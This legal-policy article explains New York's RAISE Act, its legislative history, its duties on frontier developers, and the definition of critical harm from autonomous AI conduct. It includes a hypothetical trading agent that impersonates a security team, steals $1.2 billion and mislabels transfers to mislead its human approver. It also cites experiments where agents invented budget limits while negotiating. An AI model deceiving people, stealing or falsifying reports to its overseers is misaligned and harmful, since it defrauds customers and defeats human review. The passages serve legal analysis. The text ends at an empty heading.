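# New York's RAISE Act and its definition of critical harm from autonomous AI conduct

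## What the RAISE Act is and what the June 2025 bill required

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Part of it addresses a gap in how the law deals with wrongdoing. Criminal law presupposes a person who did something forbidden intentionally, or at least recklessly. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages and spending money. It can take hundreds of these steps without anyone approving them, including steps that nobody asked for.

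If such an agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, a prosecutor could not charge the software, and the people who built it or switched it on might have had no criminal intent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and legal defenses, warned that civil courts may also struggle with such cases, because liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a person's conduct was blameworthy.

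The June 2025 bill, the text that both houses of New York's legislature passed that month, put civil duties on AI developers and did not change the state's criminal law. It required developers to plan against "critical harm", a category of mass disaster that included disasters caused by an AI model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace its text. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

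### The sponsors and their reasons

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat from the East Side of Manhattan, wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act. Government Technology, which called him the first Democrat in New York history with a computer science background, reported that the draft revived some ideas from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and tried to meet the objections that had stopped it. SB 1047 had passed California's legislature easily, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The RAISE Act* (2025), described the Act as a minimum standard for safety practices at large AI developers.

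Bores mainly argued that the companies had already promised most of what the bill required. Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill largely copied voluntary commitments that big technology companies made under President Biden and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, such as writing safety plans and attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Bores said that the companies' behavior had not matched those commitments, and that the bill required "even less than what they promised".

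In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores used New York's cybersecurity rules to explain what a law adds if responsible companies do these things anyway. Those rules require companies to run a security program, document it and notify the authorities of breaches, and Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware because of them. The comparison works well for the bill's paperwork and reporting duties but less well for its rule against deploying dangerous models, since none of those three cybersecurity duties stops a company from launching a product.

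The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, compared a powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags in a press release on the day the bill passed (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The release added that no law yet required companies to keep their voluntary safety plans, so a company could gain by cutting corners.

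Both sponsors also had to explain why a state should regulate AI. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In a joint statement with Bores, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes (2025) objected that nobody can declare AI safe once and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. Bores also wanted federal standards, but thought states had to act until Congress did.

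### From March to June 2025

Bores introduced the Assembly version, A6453, on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S6953, on 27 March. The sponsors amended each version twice and reached the final text on 9 June.

The bill lost two major provisions before it passed. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, the original version required developers to hire outside auditors, who would check compliance and report to the attorney general every year. It also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The audit rule had raised worries about cost and effectiveness, though a California working group on AI policy recommended outside audits in a report published within days of the New York vote. Without auditors, the state would have depended heavily on what developers reported about themselves.

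Both houses passed the bill on 12 June. The Assembly set aside its own version that day and took up the Senate's, as Open States (2025), a database of state legislation, records, which is why the law carries a Senate number. The reported votes by party were:

| House | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 58–1 | 37–1 | 21–0 |
| Assembly | 119–22 | 95–0 | 24–22 |

The New York State Senate's official transcript, *Regular Session* (2025), confirms the Senate total and identifies Senator Cooney, a Rochester Democrat, as the only opponent. By the reported figures, 45 of the 67 Republicans who voted supported the bill, so Bores could fairly say later that most Republicans had backed it.

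Senators did not debate the bill, which came up on the last day of the session. Only Gounardes spoke, to explain a yes vote during the roll call. Gounardes said the bill was not about everyday chatbots but about the most expensive systems at the highest level of computing power. The senator described a recent newspaper article by the head of Anthropic, a large AI company, as a plea for government to require safety plans, and warned of chemical and biological weapons. The speech did not mention AI models doing things that would be crimes if a person did them, so the floor record would not help a court determine what senators meant by that part of the bill.

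The Assembly debate was livelier. Bores answered questions for about an hour and a half, many about the bill's scope. Assemblymember Brian Maher asked whether a person who sorted a list of companies in an Excel spreadsheet could face penalties for discrimination. Bores replied that Excel was not artificial intelligence as the bill defined it, let alone one of the models it covered, and that the bill had no clauses on bias.

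### Which models and developers it covered

The bill, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), regulated "frontier models". These were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill counted only the final training run, priced at average published rates for rented cloud computing when training began. Salaries and failed experiments did not count, and a company with cheap chips of its own could not use its lower costs to avoid regulation. But if market prices had fallen until 10^26 operations cost $90 million, a new model of that size would have been outside the bill.

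The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, until the smaller model has similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Without this provision, a company could have kept the larger model in the laboratory and sold a nearly equal copy that the rules didn't cover.

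The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A small company whose only such spending was $6 million on a distilled copy would not have qualified. A buyer who acquired full rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties, and universities were exempt for academic research. The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so being based in California would not have exempted a company with customers in Manhattan.

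### What a developer had to do

Most of the duties began before a developer deployed a model. "Deploy" meant to use a frontier model or to make it foreseeably available to others, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Read literally, this covered a company that used a new model only in its own business. That matters for AI agents, which can cause harm even when only the company that built them uses them.

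The developer first had to write a safety and security protocol. It had to describe protections against critical harm and security measures to keep even sophisticated outsiders from stealing or misusing the model. It also had to explain in detail how the developer would test for danger, including whether someone could modify the model or combine it with other software to make it more dangerous, and whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control. Finally, the protocol had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

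The developer then had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets, confidential information or people's privacy. The two offices could demand a fuller version, redacted only where federal law required. The developer had to keep the complete protocol and records of its tests, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them, for as long as the model stayed in use and for five years afterward.

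Besides producing documents, a developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would still create such a risk. This deployment ban was the strongest rule in the bill and also the least exact. The bill did not specify how likely critical harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable, or whether a model's benefits counted in its favor. It also did not set up an agency to approve models before release, so the developer made the first judgment. The attorney general could challenge that judgment in court without waiting for harm to occur.

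After release, the developer had to review its protocol every year against the model's current abilities and the industry's best practices, and publish any important change. It also had to report each "safety incident" to the same two offices within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Any known case of critical harm was a safety incident. So were four lesser kinds of event, provided that they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

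- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), or unauthorized access to them or malicious use of them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

The report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a plain statement of what had happened. Developers could not knowingly make false or misleading statements in any of these documents.

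### Penalties

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, through a civil lawsuit. Penalties depended on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. For a company that came under the bill by spending over $100 million on computing, the maximum first penalty was less than a tenth of that spending. The attorney general could also ask for a court order, which could include one to keep a model off the market, and this power probably mattered more than the penalties.

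The bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it. It left other law unchanged, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence, and a developer facing a case under the bill could argue that someone else was responsible. The bill carried no prison sentences, and an AI model could not be a defendant under it.

### How a governor signs a bill on condition

A New York governor must either approve an ordinary bill as written or reject all of it, according to the legal guide *Chapter amendment vs veto in New York*. State leaders get around this with a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed. (Each new law becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws.) The governor and both houses agree on the changes, the governor signs the first bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the second soon afterward. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany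 wrote in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) that the process takes a few months at most and that it knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped or vetoed.

New York's governor has time to negotiate over a bill because the deadline for a decision starts only when the bill reaches her. Legislative leaders usually wait for the governor's office to request a bill, and the office often takes longer with controversial ones, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). The RAISE Act passed on 12 June and reached Hochul on 9 December, according to PRIA's bill tracker entry, *New York S 6953*. That left almost six months for negotiation and industry lobbying.

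Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she faulted the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) describes the bargain as one in which the governor agrees to sign rather than veto the bill only if lawmakers promptly revise it as requested.

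Hochul's signature made the June 2025 bill law at once, so it was only loosely conditional on the agreed changes. No clause canceled the law if the legislature failed to pass them. The agreement depended on trust and on the governor's power over every later bill. Lawmakers also had some power, at least on paper, because both houses had passed the bill in June by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

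Lawmakers kept their side of the agreement. The Senate passed the amendment by 58 to 1, the same margin as in June, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828* (2026). The amendment repeals the whole June article and replaces it with a new one under the same name, according to the official text from the New York State Senate. The June 2025 bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law and eight days before Hochul signed the replacement.

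### Timeline

- **5 March 2025:** Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly. Gounardes follows in the Senate on 27 March.
- **12 June 2025:** Both houses pass the final text, S6953-B.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs it as chapter 699 of the laws of 2025, with an agreement to replace its text.
- **28 January 2026:** The Senate passes the replacement, S8828. The Assembly passes it on 11 March.
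- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the replacement as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.
- **1 January 2027:** The replacement takes effect.

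## The June 2025 definition: AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

Almost every duty in the June 2025 bill, including the deployment ban, depended on the term "critical harm".

### The size of the harm and the developer's part in it

In the text that AGORA reproduces, critical harm required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". Deaths and injuries counted together, so 30 deaths and 70 serious injuries were enough. The bill did not define a serious injury or require the harm to come from a single event. An agent that stole $50,000 from each of 20,000 people over a year would have taken $1 billion, and the text did not prevent a court from adding those thefts together.

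A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Because storage counted, a developer that kept a dangerous model on a poorly protected server could share responsibility for what thieves did with the model. The bill gave no test for deciding whether a developer had materially enabled a harm.

The harm then had to happen in one of two ways. The first was through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second, the autonomous-conduct clause, covered an AI model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would have been a crime under the state's penal law if a human had done it. Only crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" counted, along with soliciting or aiding them, so the clause could cover a model that persuaded people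 to commit such crimes. The acting model did not have to be a frontier model, so the clause could still apply if a frontier model wrote the plan and a non-frontier model carried it out.

A disaster of any size was critical harm only if it happened in one of these two ways. If an AI system running a power grid misread a sensor and 150 people died, the deaths counted only if the same mistake by a human operator would have been a crime.

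The definition ended with a protection for developers. Harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

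Any developer can foresee that somebody might misuse a model, but it is much harder to prove that a particular misuse was a "probable" result of releasing it. This protection for developers mattered most for weapons, since a human would usually build or release them.

### The wording in SB 1047

The autonomous-conduct clause follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) closely, and in places word for word.

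| Element | SB 1047 | June 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Human role | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Comparison with a human | "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" | The same words |
| State of mind | "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | The same words |
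| Other kinds of harm | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity | Weapons |

New York specified a number of casualties, where California's SB 1047 had left "mass casualties" undefined. New York also doubled the damage threshold and dropped the open-ended category of comparable harms. SB 1047 expressly excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. New York's bill had no such exclusion, though a court might have reached the same result by interpreting the word "materially".

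The change in the human role is easy to miss. An agent under light supervision has "limited" supervision, so California's clause would have covered it, while New York's covered only an agent that nobody meaningfully interfered with. Even a law firm's summary written after the New York bill passed, Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), paraphrased its test as "limited human intervention". But New York also left out "oversight" and "supervision". An employee who watches an agent on a screen all day and never touches it is overseeing the agent without intervening, and New York's clause would still have applied. (California later combined the two versions in SB 53, which refers to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".)

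### Does setting a goal or approving a step count as intervention?

The bill defined neither "meaningful" nor "intervention". The better reading is that an instruction given at the start did not take a case outside the clause. To intervene normally means to step into something already under way. People also start nearly all agents, so the clause would have covered almost nothing if starting one counted as meaningful intervention. A developer could still have argued that choosing the goal is the most meaningful thing a human does with an agent.

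The case is harder when a user orders the crime itself. A user who tells an agent to "empty these accounts" leaves every step to the agent but supplies the criminal idea. The clause did not require the AI to have thought of the crime. The drafters included the words "other than at the request of a user" in the bill's definition of a safety incident but left them out of the autonomous-conduct clause, so the user's order probably made no difference to whether the clause applied. The developer could then have relied on the three conditions for harm by an intervening human.

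Whether a person's approval of a single step counted as intervention would have depended on what the person understood. Someone who can see what a payment is for and can refuse it has intervened, but someone who clicks "approve" on a summary that the agent has falsified has made no decision about the theft. A court could have chosen a simpler rule that any human checkpoint took the case outside the clause. Companies would have found that rule easier to apply but also easier to abuse, since a token approval screen is easy to add.

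### Whose state of mind?

The second test is more difficult because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014) defines most of these mental states in terms of consciousness or awareness. A person acts intentionally when the result is his "conscious objective", knowingly when he is aware of what he is doing, and recklessly when he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and "consciously disregards" it. Only criminal negligence requires no awareness. A person is criminally negligent when he fails to perceive such a risk and the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

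The physical element of a crime is also hard to apply to AI, because the Penal Law's general definitions, as published by the New York State Senate, define an "act" as a bodily movement. The words "if committed by a human" solve that problem by substituting an imaginary human for the AI, but they do not settle what mental state that human had.

One solution is to infer the AI's own intent from its behavior. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that law has always treated intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and that courts infer it from conduct because they cannot observe anyone's thoughts. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. In Gervais and Nay's experiments, AI agents whose commands failed usually tried another strategy instead of just repeating the command, and courts take that kind of persistence as a sign of purpose. In 100 simulated negotiations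 over a software license, agents invented budget limits. This shows that agents deceived without being told to, but bluffing about a budget is ordinary haggling and not close to a crime.

Another solution is to ask what a human would have been thinking. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill on AI injuries, takes this approach. If a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the AI had it unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer may not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

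New York's wording is closer to asking what a human who did the same things would have intended than to inferring the agent's own intent from its behavior. In most cases the choice would not have mattered, because both approaches rely on what the agent did and what information it had. The results would differ when an agent made a mistake that no human would make. For example, logs might show that the agent had confused customers' money with the firm's own in some bizarre way. Inferring intent from the agent's behavior would then favor innocence, while a human who did the same things would look like a thief.

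The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a German research project, uses a looser comparison than New York's. It defines an AI crime as conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with the required guilty mind. Taken alone, that definition could turn accidents into crimes. An agent that wiped a hospital's records by mistake could meet it, because a human who wiped them deliberately would be guilty. The project avoids this by also requiring the agent to pursue its goal strategically and break the law in doing so. New York's clause had no such requirement, so a court would have had to infer the imagined human's state of mind from the facts.

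TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, told Rhode Island lawmakers that AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no intent, knowledge or purpose, and called the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction". The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, also describe AI programs as agents without intentions, but say the law can either ascribe intent to them or hold them to a standard of reasonable behavior. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction they call "operational agency" for systems that act independently but are not legal persons.

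TechNet's objection is stronger in Rhode Island, where the presumption could help make a developer liable for an intentional wrong. In New York, the comparison to human crime only determined which disasters a developer had to plan against. A developer can test whether its model will defraud people without deciding whether the model intends to.

### Gross negligence, knowledge and computer crimes

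The bill's list of mental states does not match the four in New York's Penal Law, which are intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. "Gross negligence" is not one of them, but it appears in SB 1047, which suggests that the drafters copied it from there with the rest of the sentence. A court would probably have read it as criminal negligence, which also involves a "gross" deviation from proper care. The clause would then have covered criminally negligent homicide, and therefore some disasters in which an AI killed people by failing to notice a danger. Otherwise, those deaths would have counted only if the AI's conduct also amounted to recklessness or intent.

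The bill also left out knowledge, which matters for computer crimes:

- **Unauthorized use of a computer** requires only that a person knowingly use or access a computer without permission, according to the New York State Senate's *Unauthorized use of a computer* (2014). Read literally, the clause did not cover it.
- **Computer trespass** has two forms in Public.Law's *Computer trespass*. Breaking in with intent to commit a felony fits the clause. Breaking in and knowingly gaining access to computer material does not clearly fit.
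- **Computer tampering** requires a person to alter or destroy data intentionally, as Public.Law's *Computer tampering in the fourth degree* sets out, so it fits.

Knowing crimes are usually more blameworthy than reckless ones, so leaving them out while counting reckless ones would be strange, and a court might have read "intent" broadly enough to include knowledge. The gap probably mattered little in practice, because an agent that only looks around inside a computer system will rarely do $1 billion of damage, and one that does that much has probably also altered data or stolen something.

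### An invented case: a $1.2 billion fraud

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model and a Manhattan brokerage uses it to run a trading agent. A manager tells the agent to raise trading profits. Over nine days, the agent poses as the brokerage's security team, persuades customers to hand over their login codes, takes $1.2 billion from 40,000 accounts and books the money as trading gains. No employee reads the messages or approves the transfers.

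The loss was critical harm. It was above $1 billion and damaged rights in money, and the release of the model materially enabled it. There was no weapon, so the case depends on the autonomous-conduct clause. The manager set a goal and never stepped in afterward, so there was no meaningful intervention. A human who did the same would have stolen by deception, and the false identity is good evidence of "intent to defraud", which the New York State Senate's *Construction of statutes with respect to culpability requirements* gives as an example of a specific intent.

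The developer might have argued that the manager was an intervening human actor. That argument is weak because the agent, not the manager, inflicted the loss. Even if a court accepted it, a brokerage asking a trading agent for higher profits is a very probable consequence of selling the model. The dispute would then have been over whether the model was a substantial factor in the loss and whether better safeguards could have prevented the theft.

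If an employee approved the transfers knowing that the money belonged to customers, the autonomous-conduct clause did not apply, and prosecutors could charge the employee. If the agent instead labeled the transfers "routine settlements" and the employee clicked through 400 batches of $3 million each, that approval was hardly meaningful. Even if the employee had properly examined and approved one batch, and a court judged the batches separately, the remaining $1.197 billion would still have been enough to meet the damages threshold.

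A loss of $900 million would not have been critical harm, however blatant the fraud. The developer would still have had to report it, because the agent did something its user had not requested and a theft of that size is strong evidence that a larger one could happen. The deployment ban could also have applied, because it concerned the risk of critical harm.

A hacker who breaks into the brokerage and directs the agent step by step has plainly intervened, so the autonomous-conduct clause would not have applied. If the hacker types one order and logs off, the agent may have acted without meaningful intervention, but the developer could have invoked the three conditions. The attorney general would then have had to show that such a break-in was a probable consequence of the release, and might have been able to do so if the developer had ignored repeated warnings about that specific attack. In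 either case, the developer would probably have had to report the unauthorized use as a safety incident.

### What critical harm did and did not trigger

In the original case, the developer would have had to report the fraud, but it would not automatically have owed a penalty, because the bill penalized inadequate precautions. A developer that had tested the model for fraud and added appropriate safeguards could have defended itself even after customers lost $1.2 billion. One that had seen the model deceive customers in testing and released it anyway could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, less than 1 percent of that loss.

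The bill made nobody guilty of the agent's fraud, so prosecutors would still have needed a person with a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay, who oppose attributing guilt to AI, suggest looking at the decision to deploy it. In their view, a company may be reckless if it knows its system pursues goals in unpredictable ways and releases it into finance without safeguards, even if it did not foresee the particular fraud. The test records required by the June 2025 bill could have helped prosecutors by showing what the developer knew.

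To recover their money, the customers would still have had to sue the brokerage or the developer under existing law.

### Should developers pay?

Rhode Island's sponsors wanted to go further and make developers compensate victims. State Senator Victoria Gu, quoted by the local news site What's Up Newp (2025), said an earlier version of the bill was about AI that does something harmful "that the user never intended", and argued that liability would push developers to build safer systems. Under H 8052, developers would have to pay, however careful they had been, if the AI's conduct would have been a crime or grounds for a lawsuit if an adult human had done it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system was at fault. But a developer could escape liability by proving that the AI met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

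Gervais and Nay offer another argument for payment. A business that delegates a decision to an employee normally bears the risk of how the employee uses that freedom, and it should not be able to avoid that risk by using an AI agent instead. But in the $1.2 billion case, this argument applies first to the brokerage, which delegated the trading.

TechNet replied that holding developers liable regardless of care removes their incentive to invest in safety. That is overstated, because a developer that pays for every theft saves money whenever it prevents one. The objection that developers lack control is stronger. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) pointed out that the original developer often has little visibility into how others use its model. TechNet added that a developer who releases a model openly could be liable for a stranger's modifications.

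Legal scholars disagree about how well liability would work. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants trusted rules like those that make employers liable for their employees' actions. Others doubted that liability would change much once insurers paid the claims, since cyber insurance does not seem to have improved companies' security. Liability may also be unfair to a person who gave a harmless instruction to an AI that then behaved far worse than they did, as the trading agent did.

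The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, uses nearly the same definition to limit developers' liability. It keeps the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, the phrase "no meaningful human intervention" and the comparison with a human, but replaces "gross negligence" with "negligence", which widens the category. A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published the required safety protocol and transparency report, and followed the protocol before release. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

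A broader definition meant more duties for developers in New York, but under Illinois's SB 3444 it would have meant more immunity. If the trading agent took $900 million, customers could still sue a careless developer for negligence, but if it took $1.2 billion, a developer that had met the bill's conditions would owe them nothing. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. Illinois lawmakers advanced a different bill, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as close to the New York and California laws, with yearly outside audits added.

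## The industry campaign against the bill and against Alex Bores

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, was among the bill's loudest opponents. AI News reported that Anjney Midha, a partner there, called it "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill". Trade associations made more detailed arguments, and several attacked the requirement for yearly outside audits, which the legislature removed before the vote.

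### A patchwork of state laws

Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warned Governor Hochul in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that differing state laws would become "an untenable compliance nightmare". Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, took a milder position. WRVO (2025) reported that the group accepted state regulation but preferred a national standard, and that it wanted rules for specific uses of AI, such as health care decisions.

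Bores also preferred a federal law, but he said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that "the optimal version is one that exists". The legal scholar Peter Salib added that the first state law on AI disasters cannot conflict with others, and that other states could copy it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), Salib noted that Congress could still override state laws if they began to conflict.

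That reply was sound in June 2025 but weaker by the end of September, when California enacted SB 53. The two states' rules then differed on which companies they covered, how fast companies had to report incidents and whether a company could release a dangerous model. A company could still have obeyed both by following the stricter rule each time, so the differences meant extra work but didn't make the rules contradictory.

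When Hochul aligned the law with California's in December, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change as a step away from patchwork policy, consistent with its stated concern. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, thanked her for the amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but still complained of a "growing patchwork."

### The burden on startups

Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, claimed that the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, published in Transformer, reported this claim along with the sponsors' reply that the bill applied only to companies above its $100 million computing threshold. Salib pointed out that few startups have computing budgets that large, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan.

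The American Innovators Network said the bill's $100 million threshold would not protect startups. Its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, claimed that the threshold included all of a company's research over its entire life, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". The group was right that the total built up over time, but the passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only final training runs of frontier models. A company that distilled 20 models from a frontier model at $6 million each would have spent $120 million and become a large developer, but few people would call it a small startup.

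One opponent, Rinehart (2025), tried to measure the burden in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by asking several AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. These estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart described a version of the bill that still had audits. But even 2,810 hours at $200 an hour would cost $562,000, about 0.56 percent of the $100 million that a covered company had already spent.

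The bill could also hurt startups it did not cover. Many build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies and universities, predicted a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York, which would leave startups paying for something they now get free. The concern has some merit. A developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards. Because the bill required developers to test for dangerous modifications, a very capable open model would have been harder to release than a closed one. But the bill banned deployment only when a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and most open models would not have posed that risk.

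### Answering for other people's misuse

Hedger wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter. Chamber of Progress and eight other signatories had made a similar comparison in a May letter to legislative leaders, published as R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

The May letter concerned an early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, with a looser test. Under that test, a developer could be held responsible for harm caused by someone else if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The legislature then replaced that test with the passed text's three conditions for harm by an intervening human. After that change, Hedger still objected in a letter that developers would be held responsible for "unforeseen, creative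 misuses", although the reasonable foreseeability condition excluded them.

The comparison with cars also helps the bill's supporters, as Gounardes's remark about seatbelts showed. Carmakers don't pay for every crash, but they must prepare for predictable ones. Salib similarly described the bill as a duty to publish a plan and act reasonably about the risk of disaster.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) claimed that the bill would also remove legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of misuse. The passed text has no clause that does this.

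The law professor Martin Ebers made a better case in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* He objected that the bill put every duty on the original developer and none on the businesses that adapt or use its models, even though those businesses are often better placed to spot a particular danger. In the hypothetical $1.2 billion fraud, the brokerage could have stopped the theft by checking its own transfers. But only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, so Ebers's point supports adding duties for users while keeping those of developers.

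### The meaning of "unreasonable risk"

The Reason Foundation argued in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill left almost every important decision to the attorney general because it gave no examples, measurements or probabilities to show when a risk became unreasonable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

Frazier (2025) criticized the act in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, arguing that because researchers had not agreed on which safeguards were adequate, judges with little technical training would decide first, and later courts might copy their mistakes. Frazier also expected a short-staffed attorney general to sue small developers before large ones with good lawyers.

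Salib replied that these objections would apply to almost any law, because all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited staff. He also argued that flexible standards are useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because each company can choose its own.

The Reason Foundation was right that the bill set no threshold but overstated the attorney general's power. The attorney general could only sue, and a court would then have decided what was reasonable. Salib's reply works well for the duty to adopt safeguards but less well for the deployment ban. Courts can judge whether a driver was reasonable because they have seen many crashes, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters. A developer that estimated a one in 10,000 chance of critical harm could not have learned from the bill whether it was allowed to release the model.

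Hedger also argued that making companies describe how they would reduce potential harms forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The letter relied on a 2024 ruling against California by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions do not bind New York courts.

### What opponents said about autonomous AI conduct

None of these opponents attacked the autonomous-conduct clause. Frazier and Ebers described it without objecting to it. The Consumer Technology Association came closest in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), where it complained that "critical harm" forced developers to predict every hypothetical use of a model and that "safety incident" was ambiguous. It did not mention conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a human committed it.

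The opponents' main arguments do not apply well to the clause on autonomous conduct. They wanted whoever misused a model to be held responsible, but the clause covered harm a model caused without meaningful human intervention. Rinehart argued that the real danger of weapons lies in access to the materials, but an AI agent could steal money from bank accounts without any such materials.

Lawmakers had also narrowed the clause before passing it. The first version covered an AI model acting with "limited human intervention". The groups that signed the May letter were writing about that broader version and did not object to it either.

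### Lobbying and advertising in 2025

Bores told Transformer that he had sent the largest AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second one that December. Some gave detailed comments. He said that venture capital groups in California did not, and that they later spent money to defeat the bill. After the June vote, he accused Andreessen Horowitz of "calling NY Congressmembers" to get them to speak against the bill.

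The best-documented spending is that of the American Innovators Network. Transformer found that the group had:

- signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms, one of which offered to recruit people to "champion responsible AI";
- spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times;
- spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, some of which gave voters a form letter to send to the governor.

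Some of this money went toward fighting other New York bills, and it is not a total for the industry because other companies and groups campaigned too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like this one. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance ran its own advertisements.

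The American Innovators Network also sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before Hochul's decision, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Gounardes joked that the messages said the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents but plenty of public backing. Legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favor, and 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill in a June 2025 poll.

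### Leading the Future and Think Big

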